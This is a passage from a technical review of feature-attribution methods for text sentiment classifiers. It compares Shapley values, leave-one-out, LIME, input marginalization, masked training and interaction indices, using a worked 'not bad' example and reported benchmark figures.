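The averaged score for "bad" is −0.5, which has the opposite sign from its leave-one-out score. The heat-map now looks the way most readers expect, with "not" pushing toward "positive" and "bad" pushing mildly the other way. But the −0.5 averages a large negative effect and a large positive one, and no edit to this text changes the log-odds by 0.5. Readers need to see both effects to tell whether the classifier negates "bad".

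The sign of a word's Shapley value is weak evidence of how the classifier handles negation. If the classifier gave "bad" alone −1.0 instead of −2.6, and nothing else changed, the Shapley value of "bad" would be +0.3, although the classifier would still score the word as negative and the phrase as positive.

Shapley values also lose information in a more general way. *ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, 2026) builds its method on the fact that they depend only on differences between complementary versions of an input, where one version shows exactly the words the other hides. For "not bad", these differences are 1.0 between the full and the empty text and 2.0 between "not" alone and "bad" alone. The score for "not" is half their sum, or 1.5, and the score for "bad" is half of 1.0 − 2.0, or −0.5. Any classifier with the same two differences gets the same scores.

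One such classifier starts from 0.4, adds 1.5 for each "not" and subtracts 0.5 for each "bad". It treats "not" as praise rather than as a negation, yet its Shapley values for "not bad" match those of the classifier that handles the phrase correctly. Leave-one-out scores do distinguish the two here. "Not" and "bad" score +1.5 and −0.5 in the additive classifier, and +4.0 and +2.0 in the other. Interaction scores also distinguish them, because they report the joint effect of a pair of words separately.

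### Runs and sampling noise

For short texts, the average can be computed exactly. A small classifier can run all 1,024 subsets of a ten-word phrase in well under a minute. Longer texts require an estimate, which depends on the subsets the program randomly draws. In *Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification*, Yang, Yin and colleagues (2023) explained a BERT sentiment classifier's predictions on 500 Yelp reviews, repeated the calculation with five random seeds, and compared the word rankings. They also tried an older estimator that reveals the words in 25 randomly chosen orders.

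| Estimator | Rank correlation between seeds | Words shared by two top-five lists | Seconds per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP, 25 samples | 0.04 | 0.4 | 1.9 |
| KernelSHAP, 200 samples | 0.16 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| KernelSHAP, 2,000 samples | 0.37 | 2.5 | 33 |
| KernelSHAP, 8,000 samples | 0.63 | 3.7 | 123 |
| 25 random orders | 0.84 | 3.4 | 184 |

The first three sample sizes were typical of published work at the time. With 200 samples, two heat-maps of the same prediction shared on average about one of their five strongest words. Yang and colleagues suggest that single words and short phrases can have a large effect on the label, and that a small sample easily misses the combinations that matter. Stability fell as texts got longer and was already noticeably worse at 20 tokens, about the length of an SST-2 sentence. To fix this, they trained a second network that predicts the scores directly,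 in under 50 milliseconds per review.

More recent measurements support this. *QuadraSHAP* (2026) compared KernelSHAP, at 1,000 samples per text, with a near-exact calculation on four collections of texts. In the typical text, the largest error in a word's score was 10% to 43% of the highest score, depending on the collection. The comparison left out IMDb film reviews because reviews that long need far more than 1,000 samples each.

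Several better estimators run each sampled version together with its complement, and ShapleyOG also uses the results so far to choose which pair to run next. Rundel and colleagues found that ShapleyOG beat the best fixed sampling schemes for the same total computing time when a single run took at least a tenth of a second and a few thousand runs were enough. Yang and colleagues' BERT classifier needed only about 0.02 seconds per run, so drawing more samples may be simpler for small sentiment classifiers. Unlike leave-one-out scores, sampled Shapley values shown in a heat-map should come with the number of samples and a repeat under another seed.

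Programs also reduce the number of model runs by scoring several words as one unit. *Text plot*, a page in the documentation of Lundberg's SHAP library, explains the predictions of the DistilBERT classifier for SST-2 on IMDb reviews. In one review, a passage of 82 tokens has a single score of +1.306. In another, "Its not The Fisher King, but its not crap, either" has a single score of +0.977, so the score doesn't show what either "not" contributed.

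### When software subtracts the base value

Shapley values divide up the difference between the base value and the output, so a reader needs the base value, which SHAP prints, to know the starting point. For the review with *The Fisher King*, the base value is −2.17 and the output is 3.63, both in log-odds, so the words together raised the score by 5.80. The base value can differ between reviews of the same classifier, and for another review on the same page it is −0.72.

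Other software can hide it. shapiq's *Explaining Sentiment Analysis*, a worked example for a library that computes Shapley values and interactions, uses a DistilBERT classifier trained on IMDb and the sentence "I really loved this amazing film". The program replaces absent words with the mask symbol and subtracts the output for the fully masked sentence from every result. It then reports a "full-text sentiment" of 0.472 and a baseline of 0.0. The scores are 0.156 for "amazing", 0.147 for "loved", 0.137 for "really" and little for the other three words, and they sum to 0.472. (The example estimates them from a budget of 50 runs, although 64 would give exact values.)

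Subtracting the base value does not change the word scores, because they are differences and the base value cancels out, but it does change what the total means. The 0.472 is the difference between the classifier's outputs for the full sentence and the masked one, and the 0.0 does not mean that the classifier is undecided when it sees only masks. Suppose a classifier has a base value of +2.0 and the words of a review lower the log-odds by 1.5. The prediction is positive, at +0.5, but after the subtraction the display shows −1.5, which looks like a negative prediction. shapiq subtracts the base value by default but stores it, so a user can add it back. This is necessary when using the base value as evidence that a classifier leans toward one label.

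### An audit of four methods

*Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, November 2026) directly compares leave-one-out, LIME, KernelSHAP and a version of KernelSHAP that works with log-odds instead of probabilities. It allowed up to 512 subsets per text for KernelSHAP. The audit covers "decision models", a new kind of language model that returns probabilities for a list of options in one pass and writes no text. Its tasks did not include sentiment, but they included judging whether one sentence follows from another and sorting invented emergency patients by urgency.

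The audit first applied the four methods to 100 inputs and a model with 0.8 billion parameters. A further test, on four models with up to 9 billion parameters, was designed so that the words that should rank highest were known in advance. Delaunay instructed each model to rate a routine patient note as an emergency if it contained certain code words, such as "velvet" or "cobalt", and then checked whether the methods ranked those words highest, using only cases in which the model had followed the rule.

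| Measure (higher is better) | Leave-one-out | LIME | KernelSHAP | KernelSHAP, log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in probability after deleting top-ranked words, inference | 0.591 | 0.663 | 0.658 | 0.664 |
| The same, triage | 0.433 | 0.464 | 0.453 | 0.446 |
| Share of top words that people had highlighted, inference | 0.591 | 0.575 | 0.565 | 0.565 |
| Share of top words in the decisive symptom sentences, triage | 0.551 | 0.500 | 0.483 | 0.482 |
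| Code words found, either of two sufficient | 0.714 | 0.893 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Code words found, any of three sufficient | 0.643 | 0.571 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Code words found, both of two necessary | 1.000 | 0.981 | 1.000 | 0.981 |

The planted rules are the strongest evidence for averaging, because Delaunay knew which words mattered. When either of two code words was enough, deleting one left the probability of an emergency between 0.97 and 0.999, just as deleting "great" from "great, wonderful" has little effect. Leave-one-out missed more than a quarter of these code words. With three sufficient words, LIME did even worse, while both forms of KernelSHAP found all of them. When the note contained a single code word and no decoy (a word that the instructions mentioned but that did not trigger the rule), all four methods found the code word every time. With a decoy, leave-one-out missed the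 code word in one of 24 cases, and the other three methods never missed it.

On ordinary inputs the advantage is smaller and depends on the test. The averaging methods did better when Delaunay deleted several top-ranked words together, which is similar to how those methods compute their scores. But when he started from an empty text and added words in order of rank, the leave-one-out ranking raised the probability fastest in the inference task. Leave-one-out also agreed best with the words that people had highlighted, though that measures plausibility. Delaunay thinks it led on the symptom sentences because most notes contain few decisive symptoms and Shapley methods spread credit over the surrounding words.

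These gaps may not be the same size in film reviews, where repeated praise is common but rarely as redundant as a planted rule. How words were removed mattered about as much as the choice of method. When Delaunay replaced words with a mask symbol instead of deleting them, KernelSHAP's result on the first measure fell from 0.658 to 0.584, a drop larger than its lead over leave-one-out.

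## The view that a removed word must be replaced by a plausible one

Leave-one-out, LIME and KernelSHAP all run the classifier on sentences with words missing. Such sentences are rare in the classifier's training data, which makes them out-of-distribution inputs. The output may change because the word is missing or because the sentence is now broken, and the word's score mixes the two effects. Some researchers conclude that an explanation should instead replace the word with plausible alternatives.

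### How a gap can distort a score

Harbecke and Alt imagine a classifier that treats ungrammatical text as negative. It correctly labels "It's a masterpiece." as positive. Deleting "masterpiece" leaves "It's a .", which the classifier labels as negative because it is ungrammatical. Deleting other words can have the same effect, so many words in a positive review seem to support the positive label whether or not they carry any sentiment. Deleting words from a negative review doesn't change the prediction, so no word seems to matter.

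Kim and colleagues note in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* that neural networks tend to be less confident about unfamiliar inputs. If any gap lowers confidence, even an unimportant word will appear to matter somewhat. When zeros fill the gaps, their heat-maps of SST-2 sentences show high scores for punctuation marks and the word "to". Words that human raters had marked as neutral scored 0.175 on average with zeros and 0.053 with their own method. But a classifier may react to words people consider neutral, so these figures show that the new heat-maps are more plausible but not necessarily more faithful.

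Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, find the usual argument too weak. They point out that a single trained classifier's output undoubtedly changed because its input did. Asking what the classifier would have predicted if it had been trained on broken sentences means asking about a different classifier.

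Their own objection is that people expect a word's score to reflect what the classifier learned from its data, but the data do not determine how it responds to inputs that never occur in them. That response depends partly on accidents such as the random numbers from which training started. In their example, a developer trains BERT to classify single words from a sentiment dictionary. Masking the only word leaves just the mask symbol, so every explanation compares the output for a word with the output for a symbol that never appeared in the developer's training data. Suppose that the output for the mask symbol is +1 in log-odds after one training run and −1 after another, and that the two classifiers agree on every real word. A mildly positive word with log-odds of +0.5 then scores −0.5 in the first classifier and +1.5 in the second.

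### Input marginalization

Harbecke and Alt and Kim's group proposed nearly the same remedy in 2020. Kim's group named it input marginalization. It uses a masked language model, such as BERT before fine-tuning, to guess what could fill the gap. To score word i in a text x:

1. Replace word i with the mask symbol and run BERT, which gives every token in its vocabulary a likelihood of standing there.
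2. Put each candidate w into the gap and run the classifier on the completed sentence.
3. Average the classifier's probabilities, weighting each one by the candidate's likelihood.
4. Subtract the log-odds of this average from the log-odds for the original text.

With q for BERT's likelihoods and p for the classifier's probabilities, the average is

p̄ᵢ = Σ_w q(w | x without i) × p(positive | x with w in place of i),

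and the score is log-odds(p(positive | x)) − log-odds(p̄ᵢ). Harbecke and Alt leave out the logarithms and subtract the average probability directly. They also draw 100 substitutes at random from BERT's likelihoods instead of going through the vocabulary.

The full sum needs 30,522 runs of the classifier for each word. Kim and colleagues skip candidate replacements with a likelihood below 0.00001, which leaves 791 per word on average. The resulting scores correlate at 0.9999 with those from the full sum. A 20-word sentence still takes almost 16,000 runs, compared with 21 for leave-one-out. Pham and colleagues use only the ten most likely candidates, which cuts this to about 200 runs.

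Marginalization can find words that deletion misses. In the fragment "forced, familiar and thoroughly condescending", deletion gave "forced" little weight. Harbecke and Alt found that the prediction stayed negative when BERT replaced "forced" with "cold" or "old", but became positive with "warm", "beautiful" or "wonderful". Because some replacements changed the prediction, marginalization gave "forced" a high score. Across the SST-2 development set, marginalization scores had an average correlation of only 0.52 with scores from deletion and 0.47 with scores from the unknown-word symbol.

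A marginalized score measures a word's effect on the prediction relative to that of its likely replacements. Kim and colleagues describe a negative review in which "bit" softens "disappointing". Their method counts "bit" as evidence against the negative label, because the reviewer could have used a stronger word such as "very". Replacing "bit" with zeros did not show this effect.

Comparing a word with plausible replacements does not make "not bad" any easier to read. Suppose that BERT fills the gap in "not ___" with "good" (likelihood 0.5), "bad" (0.3) or "funny" (0.2), and that the classifier from the earlier sections gives "not bad" a positive probability of 0.80 and "not good" and "not funny" 0.10 each. The weighted average is 0.05 + 0.24 + 0.02 = 0.31, or −0.8 in log-odds. "Not bad" has log-odds of +1.4, so "bad" scores +2.2, close to its leave-one-out score of +2.0. The heat-map still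 colours "bad" as praise, but with better reason, because "bad" after "not" gives a higher positive probability than most of the words that could have replaced it.

### Tests that remove words the same way as the method

Kim's group adapted the deletion metric, a common test that removes the highest-scoring words and tracks the classifier's confidence. It measures the area under the confidence curve, so lower is better. To avoid creating new gaps, the group replaced the words with ones predicted by BERT, and stopped at 20% of the tokens because BERT's predictions get worse when much of the text is missing. On 700 SST-2 sentences, marginalization scored best at 0.497, against 0.517 for the unknown-word symbol and 0.528 for zeros. Kim's group did not try simply deleting each word.

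Pham and colleagues repeated the experiment with plain deletion added, and ran both forms of the test on a BERT classifier for SST-2.

| Way of computing the scores (lower is better) | Test deletes words | Test replaces words with BERT's guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Marginalization | 0.473 | 0.492 |
| Leave-one-out, padding symbol (zero) | 0.437 | 0.497 |
| Leave-one-out, unknown-word symbol | 0.446 | 0.505 |
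| Leave-one-out, deletion | 0.424 | 0.507 |

Marginalization is best in one column and worst in the other, and deletion shows the opposite pattern. Each method does well when the test alters sentences the way the method does. Pham and colleagues found the same pattern for marginalization when they used RoBERTa to generate the substitutes. The result that had supported marginalization is therefore weak evidence of which scores are more faithful.

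The same bias affects two other standard metrics. Comprehensiveness measures how much removing the highest-scoring words lowers the predicted label's probability. Sufficiency measures how much removing all the other words lowers it. A good explanation should have high comprehensiveness and, despite the name, low sufficiency. Researchers still rely on both metrics. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) applies them to six language models, and the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* uses a version that counts changed labels instead of measuring changes in probability.

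Another test, remove-and-retrain, is meant to separate the effect of losing a word from the effect of breaking the sentence. The experimenter deletes the highest-scoring words from every training and development text, trains a new classifier on what is left, and measures its accuracy. Because the new classifier was trained on texts with gaps, a large fall in accuracy should mean that the deleted words were informative. Pham and colleagues trained five classifiers for each setting. With no words removed, accuracy was 92.6%.

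| Share of words removed | Leave-one-out | Marginalization | Random words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 74.6% | 76.2% | 89.2% |
| 20% | 68.9% | 70.1% | 87.8% |
| 30% | 67.9% | 66.5% | 85.6% |

Both methods find far more informative words than chance does, but their results are hard to distinguish. Only the difference at 10% is statistically significant (p = 0.037), and none of the three differences was significant when BERT refilled the gaps before retraining. One significant result in six comparisons is weak evidence that leave-one-out is better, but there is no sign of the advantage marginalization should have.

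Pham and colleagues also compared the heat-maps with the phrases that human raters had graded clearly positive or negative. They measured overlap as the number of words that both the heat-map and the raters highlighted, divided by the number that either highlighted. The overlap was 0.2377 for marginalization and 0.2756 for leave-one-out. Of the words marginalization highlighted, 51% were also highlighted by the raters, against 48% for leave-one-out, but it captured only 52% of the raters' words, against 61%. These figures measure plausibility, which may have nothing to do with faithfulness. *ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) found almost no correlation between the two (absolute value below 0.04) for three language models on a task about whether one sentence follows from another.

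### Words that the context gives away

A more basic problem is that BERT may put the original word back, which leaves the classifier's input unchanged. Pham and colleagues found that BERT's top prediction was the original word for 49% of the tokens in SST, with an average likelihood of 0.82 in those cases.

The effect follows from the formula. If BERT gives the original word a likelihood of q, the fall in probability is

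(1 − q) × (p(positive | x) − the average probability with the other candidates).

If BERT gives the original word a likelihood of 0.82, marginalizing that word can lower the classifier's predicted probability by at most 0.18, however much the classifier depends on it. In a review that calls a film "a good stepping stone for director Sprecher", BERT gives both "stepping" and "stone" a likelihood of about 0.98, and both get scores near zero. An explanation of a classifier should change greatly when part of the classifier is randomised, but when Pham and colleagues gave the output layer random weights, three separate times, these two scores hardly changed. Across SST-2, randomising this layer reversed the sign of 62% of the marginalized scores, compared with 71% of the leave-one-out scores.

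Pham and colleagues go too far in concluding that predictable words always score near zero. The ceiling of 1 − q applies to probabilities, but Kim's group uses log-odds. If the classifier is 99.96% confident and every other candidate word would make it certain of the opposite label, the average probability falls to 0.82, a drop of 6.3 in log-odds. A predictable word can therefore score high when the classifier is very confident and the alternatives reverse its prediction. The alternatives in the "stepping stone" review, such as "rolling" and "casting", evidently don't reverse it.

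It is also debatable whether a score near zero is wrong. Harbecke and Alt interpret the score as the information that a word adds for the model, and "stone" adds little once the reader has seen "stepping". But the scores would mislead somebody who wants to know which words the classifier uses, because each word makes the other predictable and both score near zero. Leave-one-out similarly gives low scores to both words in "great, wonderful", because either word is enough for the classifier. Marginalization gives low scores whenever BERT can easily guess each word from the other, even if the classifier needs both.

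### One gap or many

Whether a removed word needs a plausible replacement depends on how many words are missing. Pham and colleagues measured this on the SST development sentences, which their classifier labelled with 87.83% accuracy. Deleting one word lowered accuracy by 3.52 points, and replacing it using BERT lowered accuracy by 2.20 points. Accuracy fell by 16.38 points on LIME's samples, which lack half their words on average. They conclude that deleting a single word does too little damage to require a realistic replacement.

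Accuracy is a blunt measure here because it changes only when a predicted label changes. A gap that lowered the log-odds by 1 in every sentence would leave most labels unchanged but still add 1 to every word's score. The small loss of accuracy does rule out the extreme case that Harbecke and Alt imagine, in which broken grammar regularly turns a positive prediction into a negative one.

Plausible replacement did help LIME. Pham and colleagues filled each gap in LIME's samples with BERT's top prediction and repeated the remove-and-retrain test on SST-2. Lower accuracy in this test again indicates a better explanation.

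| Share of words removed | LIME | LIME with BERT's guesses |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.5% | 74.0% |
| 20% | 75.3% | 72.2% |
| 30% | 77.5% | 70.8% |

The version with BERT's guesses also did better when BERT refilled the gaps before retraining, although it had almost no lead at 30% (70.5% against 70.6%). Its overlap with the human highlights was nearly the same as ordinary LIME's (0.317 against 0.319).

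In the table, accuracy with ordinary LIME rises when the share of deleted words goes from 20% to 30%, which is odd because the new classifier has less text to work with. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, warn that remove-and-retrain leaks the correct label, presumably because the label influences which words are deleted and the gaps then hint at the label. Some of ordinary LIME's disadvantage may come from this leak. Madsen et al. also object that the test examines a newly trained classifier rather than the one whose predictions needed explaining.

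Hase and colleagues got a much worse result for replacement. They used five methods to remove a random 20%, 50% or 80% of the words from SST-2 sentences and from a set of sentence pairs, then checked how often BERT and RoBERTa classifiers still gave the right label. The two best methods were inserting the mask symbol and stopping the network from drawing on the removed tokens. Marginalization, which replaces the removed words with plausible ones, was often more than ten points worse than the best method.

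The comparison was uneven. According to the *Supplement to “The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods”*, each of the other four methods got ten random removals per text and a majority vote, while marginalization got only one removal because it is slow. Lost accuracy is also weak evidence that a sentence was unfamiliar to the classifier, since replacing "dull" with "lovely" gives a natural sentence that no longer matches its original label.

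### Making gaps familiar to the classifier

A developer can also train the classifier on texts with missing words instead of filling the gaps. For every text in a training batch, Hase and colleagues add a copy with the same label and between 50% and 95% of its tokens removed. This improved accuracy on texts with missing tokens by up to 22.9 points and almost erased the differences between ways of removing words. Accuracy on intact SST-2 sentences fell only slightly, from 92.9% to 92.4%.

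The training also made explanations score worse. For short SST-2 sentences, Hase and colleagues could check every possible choice of words to find the best comprehensiveness any explanation could reach. This fell from 56.3 points of probability in ordinary classifiers to 49.3 in those with the extra training, and the best sufficiency worsened from −0.9 to 2.7. They argue that extreme outputs are easier to produce with inputs a classifier never learned to handle. If so, the high scores that explanations get on ordinary classifiers come partly from the damage to the sentence.

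Madsen and colleagues extend the idea to any number of missing words. During fine-tuning, they leave half of each batch intact. For each text in the other half, they pick a masking rate between 0% and 100% and mask that share of the tokens at random. RoBERTa classifiers trained this way lost no accuracy on intact text across 16 datasets, though some needed about twice as much training. The clearest sign that the method worked comes from texts with every token masked, where a classifier can do no better than guess the most common label, apart from what it can infer from the text's length. Classifiers trained with masking matched the accuracy of that guess, while ordinary classifiers did worse.

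They also checked for unfamiliar inputs directly, by comparing the network's internal activations on masked test sentences with those on masked validation sentences. Only the classifiers trained with masking passed consistently. Passing does not prove that the inputs are familiar, but earlier studies had mostly assumed they were without testing it.

With this check in place, Madsen and colleagues masked the highest-scoring tokens step by step, recomputed the scores after each step, and measured how far accuracy fell below its level with random masking. On SST-2, leave-one-out scored 51.6 on their scale, Integrated Gradients 31.8, and a plain gradient score 12.2. A search for the most damaging order of masking reached 56.4, so leave-one-out came close to the best result they found, with far less computation. Leave-one-out dropped to 16.6 when they ignored the sign of its scores, which shows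 whether a word supported or opposed the label.

Pham and colleagues' complaint applies here too, since leave-one-out and the test both mask tokens. Madsen and colleagues instead attribute the strong results of masking-based scores to the classifier's training on masked inputs. That training does reduce the worry that masking produces nonsense inputs.

Masked training doesn't help a user explain a classifier already in service, such as the DistilBERT model for SST-2, because retraining would produce a different classifier. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, propose a fix that needs less computation and leaves the network unchanged. They noticed that masking pushes predictions systematically toward one class. For instance, hiding irrelevant parts of a brain scan led a classifier to label it "healthy" even though the tumour was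 still visible. Their method replaces the network's output scores z for a masked input with Wz + b, choosing W and b so that predictions on masked inputs match those on the full inputs as closely as possible. With two labels, this means fitting six numbers. On medical images, medical questions and patient records, the method often did as well as retraining, but they did not test it on sentiment.

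### Large language models as a source of substitutes

BERT fills several gaps at once less reliably than it fills one, whereas a large language model can rewrite the whole sentence fluently. *LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Polat and colleagues, 2026) keeps LIME's linear fit but uses Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write the samples. Each of the 20 samples keeps some of the original words unchanged and replaces the others. The replacements are meant to preserve the classifier's label in half of the samples and reverse it in the rest.

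The evaluation of LIME-LLM used 50 SST-2 sentences that a BERT classifier had labelled correctly, and compared each method's word scores with the words that two people had highlighted. The main measure is the chance that a highlighted word scores higher than one that is not highlighted, so guessing gives 0.5. LIME-LLM reached 0.681, Integrated Gradients 0.665, SHAP 0.529 and ordinary LIME 0.510. On a second measure, which penalises high scores for words outside the highlights more heavily, LIME-LLM got 0.425, below SHAP's 0.455.

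Mihaila and colleagues describe the result as better fidelity, but agreement with human highlights measures plausibility. The design also makes agreement likely for reasons unrelated to the classifier. In the samples meant to reverse the label, the procedure masks strong sentiment words, and Claude is told not to replace them with synonyms. Claude's judgment of which words carry the sentiment therefore shapes the samples before the classifier receives them. When GPT-4.1 wrote the samples instead, the main score fell to 0.578 with the same classifier and sentences, and an explanation of BERT should not depend this much on which model wrote the samples.

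### Evaluating explanations of newer models

Decoder-only models, such as Llama and Mistral, read text from left to right to predict the next token, and can be prompted for a sentiment label. They usually have no mask symbol, so some tests switch tokens off by setting their vectors to zero. One such test keeps each token with a probability equal to its attribution score, so that it uses all the scores and not only the top few. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found this procedure flawed because a method that gives every token a high score keeps more of the text. On IMDb reviews, random scores kept 80 words on average and Integrated Gradients kept 18. Random scores also did better on sufficiency, 0.132 against 0.089, where higher is better.

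Their correction raises every score to a power, chosen separately for each text and method, so that all methods keep the same expected share of words. They then repeat the test for shares from 5% to 95%. On SST-2, random scores now ranked last of nine methods for sufficiency with both models, but for comprehensiveness they ranked first with one model and second with the other. No method was clearly best for sufficiency across the five datasets, and explanations generally beat random scores only when more than half of the words remained. Huang and Chan cannot say whether this is because the models need that much context or because the methods rank the top words wrongly. They also acknowledge that zeroed vectors may still differ from anything in natural text.

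Basu and Chakraborty compare deletion with replacement, using seven language models and four datasets. They keep the top-scoring 20% of the tokens and either delete the rest or overwrite them with tokens from other texts, excluding tokens that reveal the label. They then count how many of 50 random sets of the same size preserve the prediction less well than the chosen tokens. In their example, "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" has a 0.78 probability of being positive, and an empty text has 0.50. Keeping only "gorgeous" and "seductive" gives 0.72 with deletion and 0.61 with replacement. The two words beat 92% of the random sets with deletion and 68% with replacement.

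For scores based on attention weights, switching from deletion to replacement changed the conclusion in 5 of 28 combinations of model and dataset. The largest gap was 44 percentage points. Deletion usually gave higher figures on short texts such as SST-2 sentences, and replacement usually gave higher ones on long film reviews, where deleting 80% of the words leaves very little. The overwritten example, "gorgeous a seductive an", is hardly more natural than "gorgeous seductive", although Basu and Chakraborty regard their replacements as closer to normal input. They recommend running both tests and treating any gap between the results as a measure of uncertainty.

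## The view that negation needs scores for combinations of words

"Not" has no fixed sentiment because it acts on another word, so a heat-map with one number per word cannot describe its effect. In *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019) argue that negation should appear as an interaction between the negation word and the sentiment word it modifies. They write that a sentiment network that shows no such interaction needs fixing.

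### The interaction in "not bad"

An interaction is what remains of two words' joint effect after subtracting their separate effects. With v for the classifier's output, it is

v(both) − v(first) − v(second) + v(neither).

Each of the four outputs includes the base value, and adding the last term cancels it. For the invented classifier that reads "not bad" correctly, the interaction is 1.4 − (−0.6) − (−2.6) + 0.4 = 5.0. The phrase then breaks down as follows.

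| Part | Log-odds |
|---|---|
| Base value | +0.4 |
| "not" on its own | −1.0 |
| "bad" on its own | −3.0 |
| "not" and "bad" together | +5.0 |
| Full phrase | +1.4 |

The interaction of 5.0 means that "not" changes the effect of "bad" from −3.0 to +2.0. An interaction of 2.0 would only have weakened the effect to −1.0. The interaction has to exceed 3.0 to make the effect positive, so its size means little unless it is compared with the word's own effect.

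The scores from earlier sections disagree about "bad" because they share out the same 5.0 differently.

| Score | Part of the 5.0 given to each word | "not" | "bad" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word added to an empty text | none | −1.0 | −3.0 | −4.0 |
| Shapley value | half | +1.5 | −0.5 | +1.0 |
| Leave-one-out | all | +4.0 | +2.0 | +6.0 |

Leave-one-out counts the interaction twice, so its scores exceed the phrase's total effect by exactly 5.0. The interaction can also be used to identify the two invented classifiers that don't negate, because it is zero for both the one that ignores "not" and the one that treats it as praise.

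However, a positive interaction does not prove negation. Words that repeat each other also interact. In "great, wonderful", the interaction is 3.6 − 3.4 − 3.4 + 0.4 = −2.8, because the second compliment adds little to the first. Two criticisms interact positively for the same reason. If a classifier treats "not" as a mild criticism and gives "not bad" log-odds of −3.0, with the other three outputs unchanged, the interaction is +0.6 even though the classifier wrongly scores the phrase as negative.

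The measured interaction also depends on the output scale. If two compliments each add exactly 3 to a starting log-odds of zero, they have no interaction in log-odds. In probability, the four outputs are 0.50, 0.953, 0.953 and 0.998, and the same formula gives −0.41, only because probabilities flatten out near 1.

### From pairs to larger groups

In "not very good", the three words may produce something together that no two of them produce. The general measure is the Harsanyi dividend, named after the game theorist John Harsanyi. For a group L of words it is

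μ(L) = Σ (−1)^(|L| − |S|) × v(S),

where the sum runs over every set S of words from L, including the empty set and L itself. For one word this is the effect of adding it to an empty text, and for two words it is the interaction above. For three words a, b and c it is

v(abc) − v(ab) − v(ac) − v(bc) + v(a) + v(b) + v(c) − v(none).

The base value and the dividends of all groups add up to the output on the full text. In *Towards Symbolic XAI*, Schnake, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues (2024) use this fact to place the familiar scores in one scheme. A word's leave-one-out score is the sum of the dividends of every group that contains it. Its Shapley value is the same sum with each dividend divided by the number of words in the group. If "not very good" had a three-word dividend of −3, that dividend would add −3 to each word's leave-one-out score and −1 to its Shapley value.

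The difficulty is that a 20-word sentence has more than a million groups. An exact Shapley calculation needs as many runs, but it condenses them into 20 numbers. The dividends of large groups are also sensitive to noise. The dividend of a ten-word group is calculated by adding and subtracting 1,024 outputs, so if each output were off by about 0.1 at random, the dividend would typically be off by about 3.2. In *SPEX*, Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) avoided dividends in their own calculations because of this sensitivity.

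Most researchers therefore stop at pairs, of which a 20-word sentence has 190. The Shapley-Taylor index, which Dhamdhere and colleagues proposed, assigns the effects of larger groups to the pairs. Each single word's score is its effect when added to an empty text. Each pair's score is its average interaction over all orders in which the words could be revealed, calculated each time given the words that came before both. A three-word dividend of 6 adds 2 to each of its three pairs, so the scores still add up to the correct total. The older Shapley interaction index adds 3 to each pair, or 9 in all. Dhamdhere and colleagues object that it exaggerates interactions and sometimes gives them what looks like the wrong sign.

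For "not bad" alone, both indices give 5.0. In longer texts, the choice of index can change which terms rank highest. *Faith-Shap* (2022) compares several indices on a negative film review that begins "I rented this movie to get an easy". Under the paper's own index, eight of the ten strongest terms are single words, led by "instead" at −0.321. Under Shapley-Taylor, all ten are pairs. The lists share two entries, including the pair "headache" and "instead", which has similar scores in both (0.252 and 0.268).

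### Symbolic XAI

Schnake and colleagues use the dividends to answer specific questions, which they call queries. A query combines words using "and" and "without", and its score is the sum of the dividends of all word groups that satisfy it. In the invented two-word example, "not and bad" scores +5.0 and "bad without not" scores −3.0. In a longer sentence, the score for "not and bad" also includes the dividends of larger groups that contain both words.

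Some queries don't require computing the dividends. The score for "not and bad" is the sum of the two leave-one-out scores minus the effect of removing both words at once, or 4.0 + 2.0 − 1.0 = 5.0. Scoring one pair takes four runs of the classifier, whatever the length of the sentence, and scoring all 190 pairs in a 20-word sentence takes 211. Each run removes at most two words, which also limits the problem of out-of-distribution inputs.

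Schnake and colleagues tested their method on a BERT classifier trained on SST-2. For "That was not bad", an ordinary heat-map gave high scores to both "not" and "bad". The query "not and bad" scored high, while "not without bad" and "bad without not" scored low, so they conclude that neither word has much influence without the other. For "not very good", the group of all three words and the pair "not" and "good" had much larger terms than any other group.

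The low score for "bad without not" is odd if it was computed by removing words, since a classifier that has learned the word "bad" should react to it strongly. The method used to compute the terms may explain the low score. Besides masking, the framework allows relevance propagation, which traces the output score backwards through the network and divides it among sequences of tokens, with one token for each layer. A group's term is the sum of the shares given to sequences that contain all of the group's words and no others. The terms for "not very good" were computed this way. This procedure avoids giving the classifier sentences with missing words, but as a result, a small term for "bad" is little evidence of how the classifier would label "bad" by itself.

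Queries can also distinguish what a phrase contributes in its sentence from what it contributes with everything else absent, which a single score blurs. For treebank phrases, scores with everything else absent matched the human ratings better, as expected, since the raters saw the phrases without context. For passages that people had marked as evidence in full film reviews, scores in context matched better. Agreement with people measures plausibility, but the reversal suggests that the two queries capture different things.

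Schnake and colleagues tested faithfulness by removing words one at a time, trying to push the output for the target class as low or as high as possible. They averaged the output over the whole sequence of removals.

| Average output | Symbolic XAI | Relevance propagation, single words | PredDiff, one word at a time | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treebank, aiming low | −0.39 | 0.14 | 0.42 | 3.91 |
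| Treebank, aiming high | 6.71 | 6.49 | 6.62 | 3.65 |
| Long reviews, aiming low | −5.42 | −4.78 | −4.52 | 0.27 |
| Long reviews, aiming high | 6.16 | 5.47 | 5.40 | 0.23 |

Symbolic XAI did best throughout, though its lead on treebank sentences was small when the goal was a high model output. Part of its lead may be unrelated to interactions, because it chose each word based on those already removed, while the single-word methods ranked all the words once at the start.

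When nobody supplies a query, a search can look for the one that best matches the dividends. Schnake and colleagues ran this search on sentences with "but". To limit computation, it considers only groups of up to four words, though a 20-word sentence still has 6,195 such groups.

### When the masked text is not neutral

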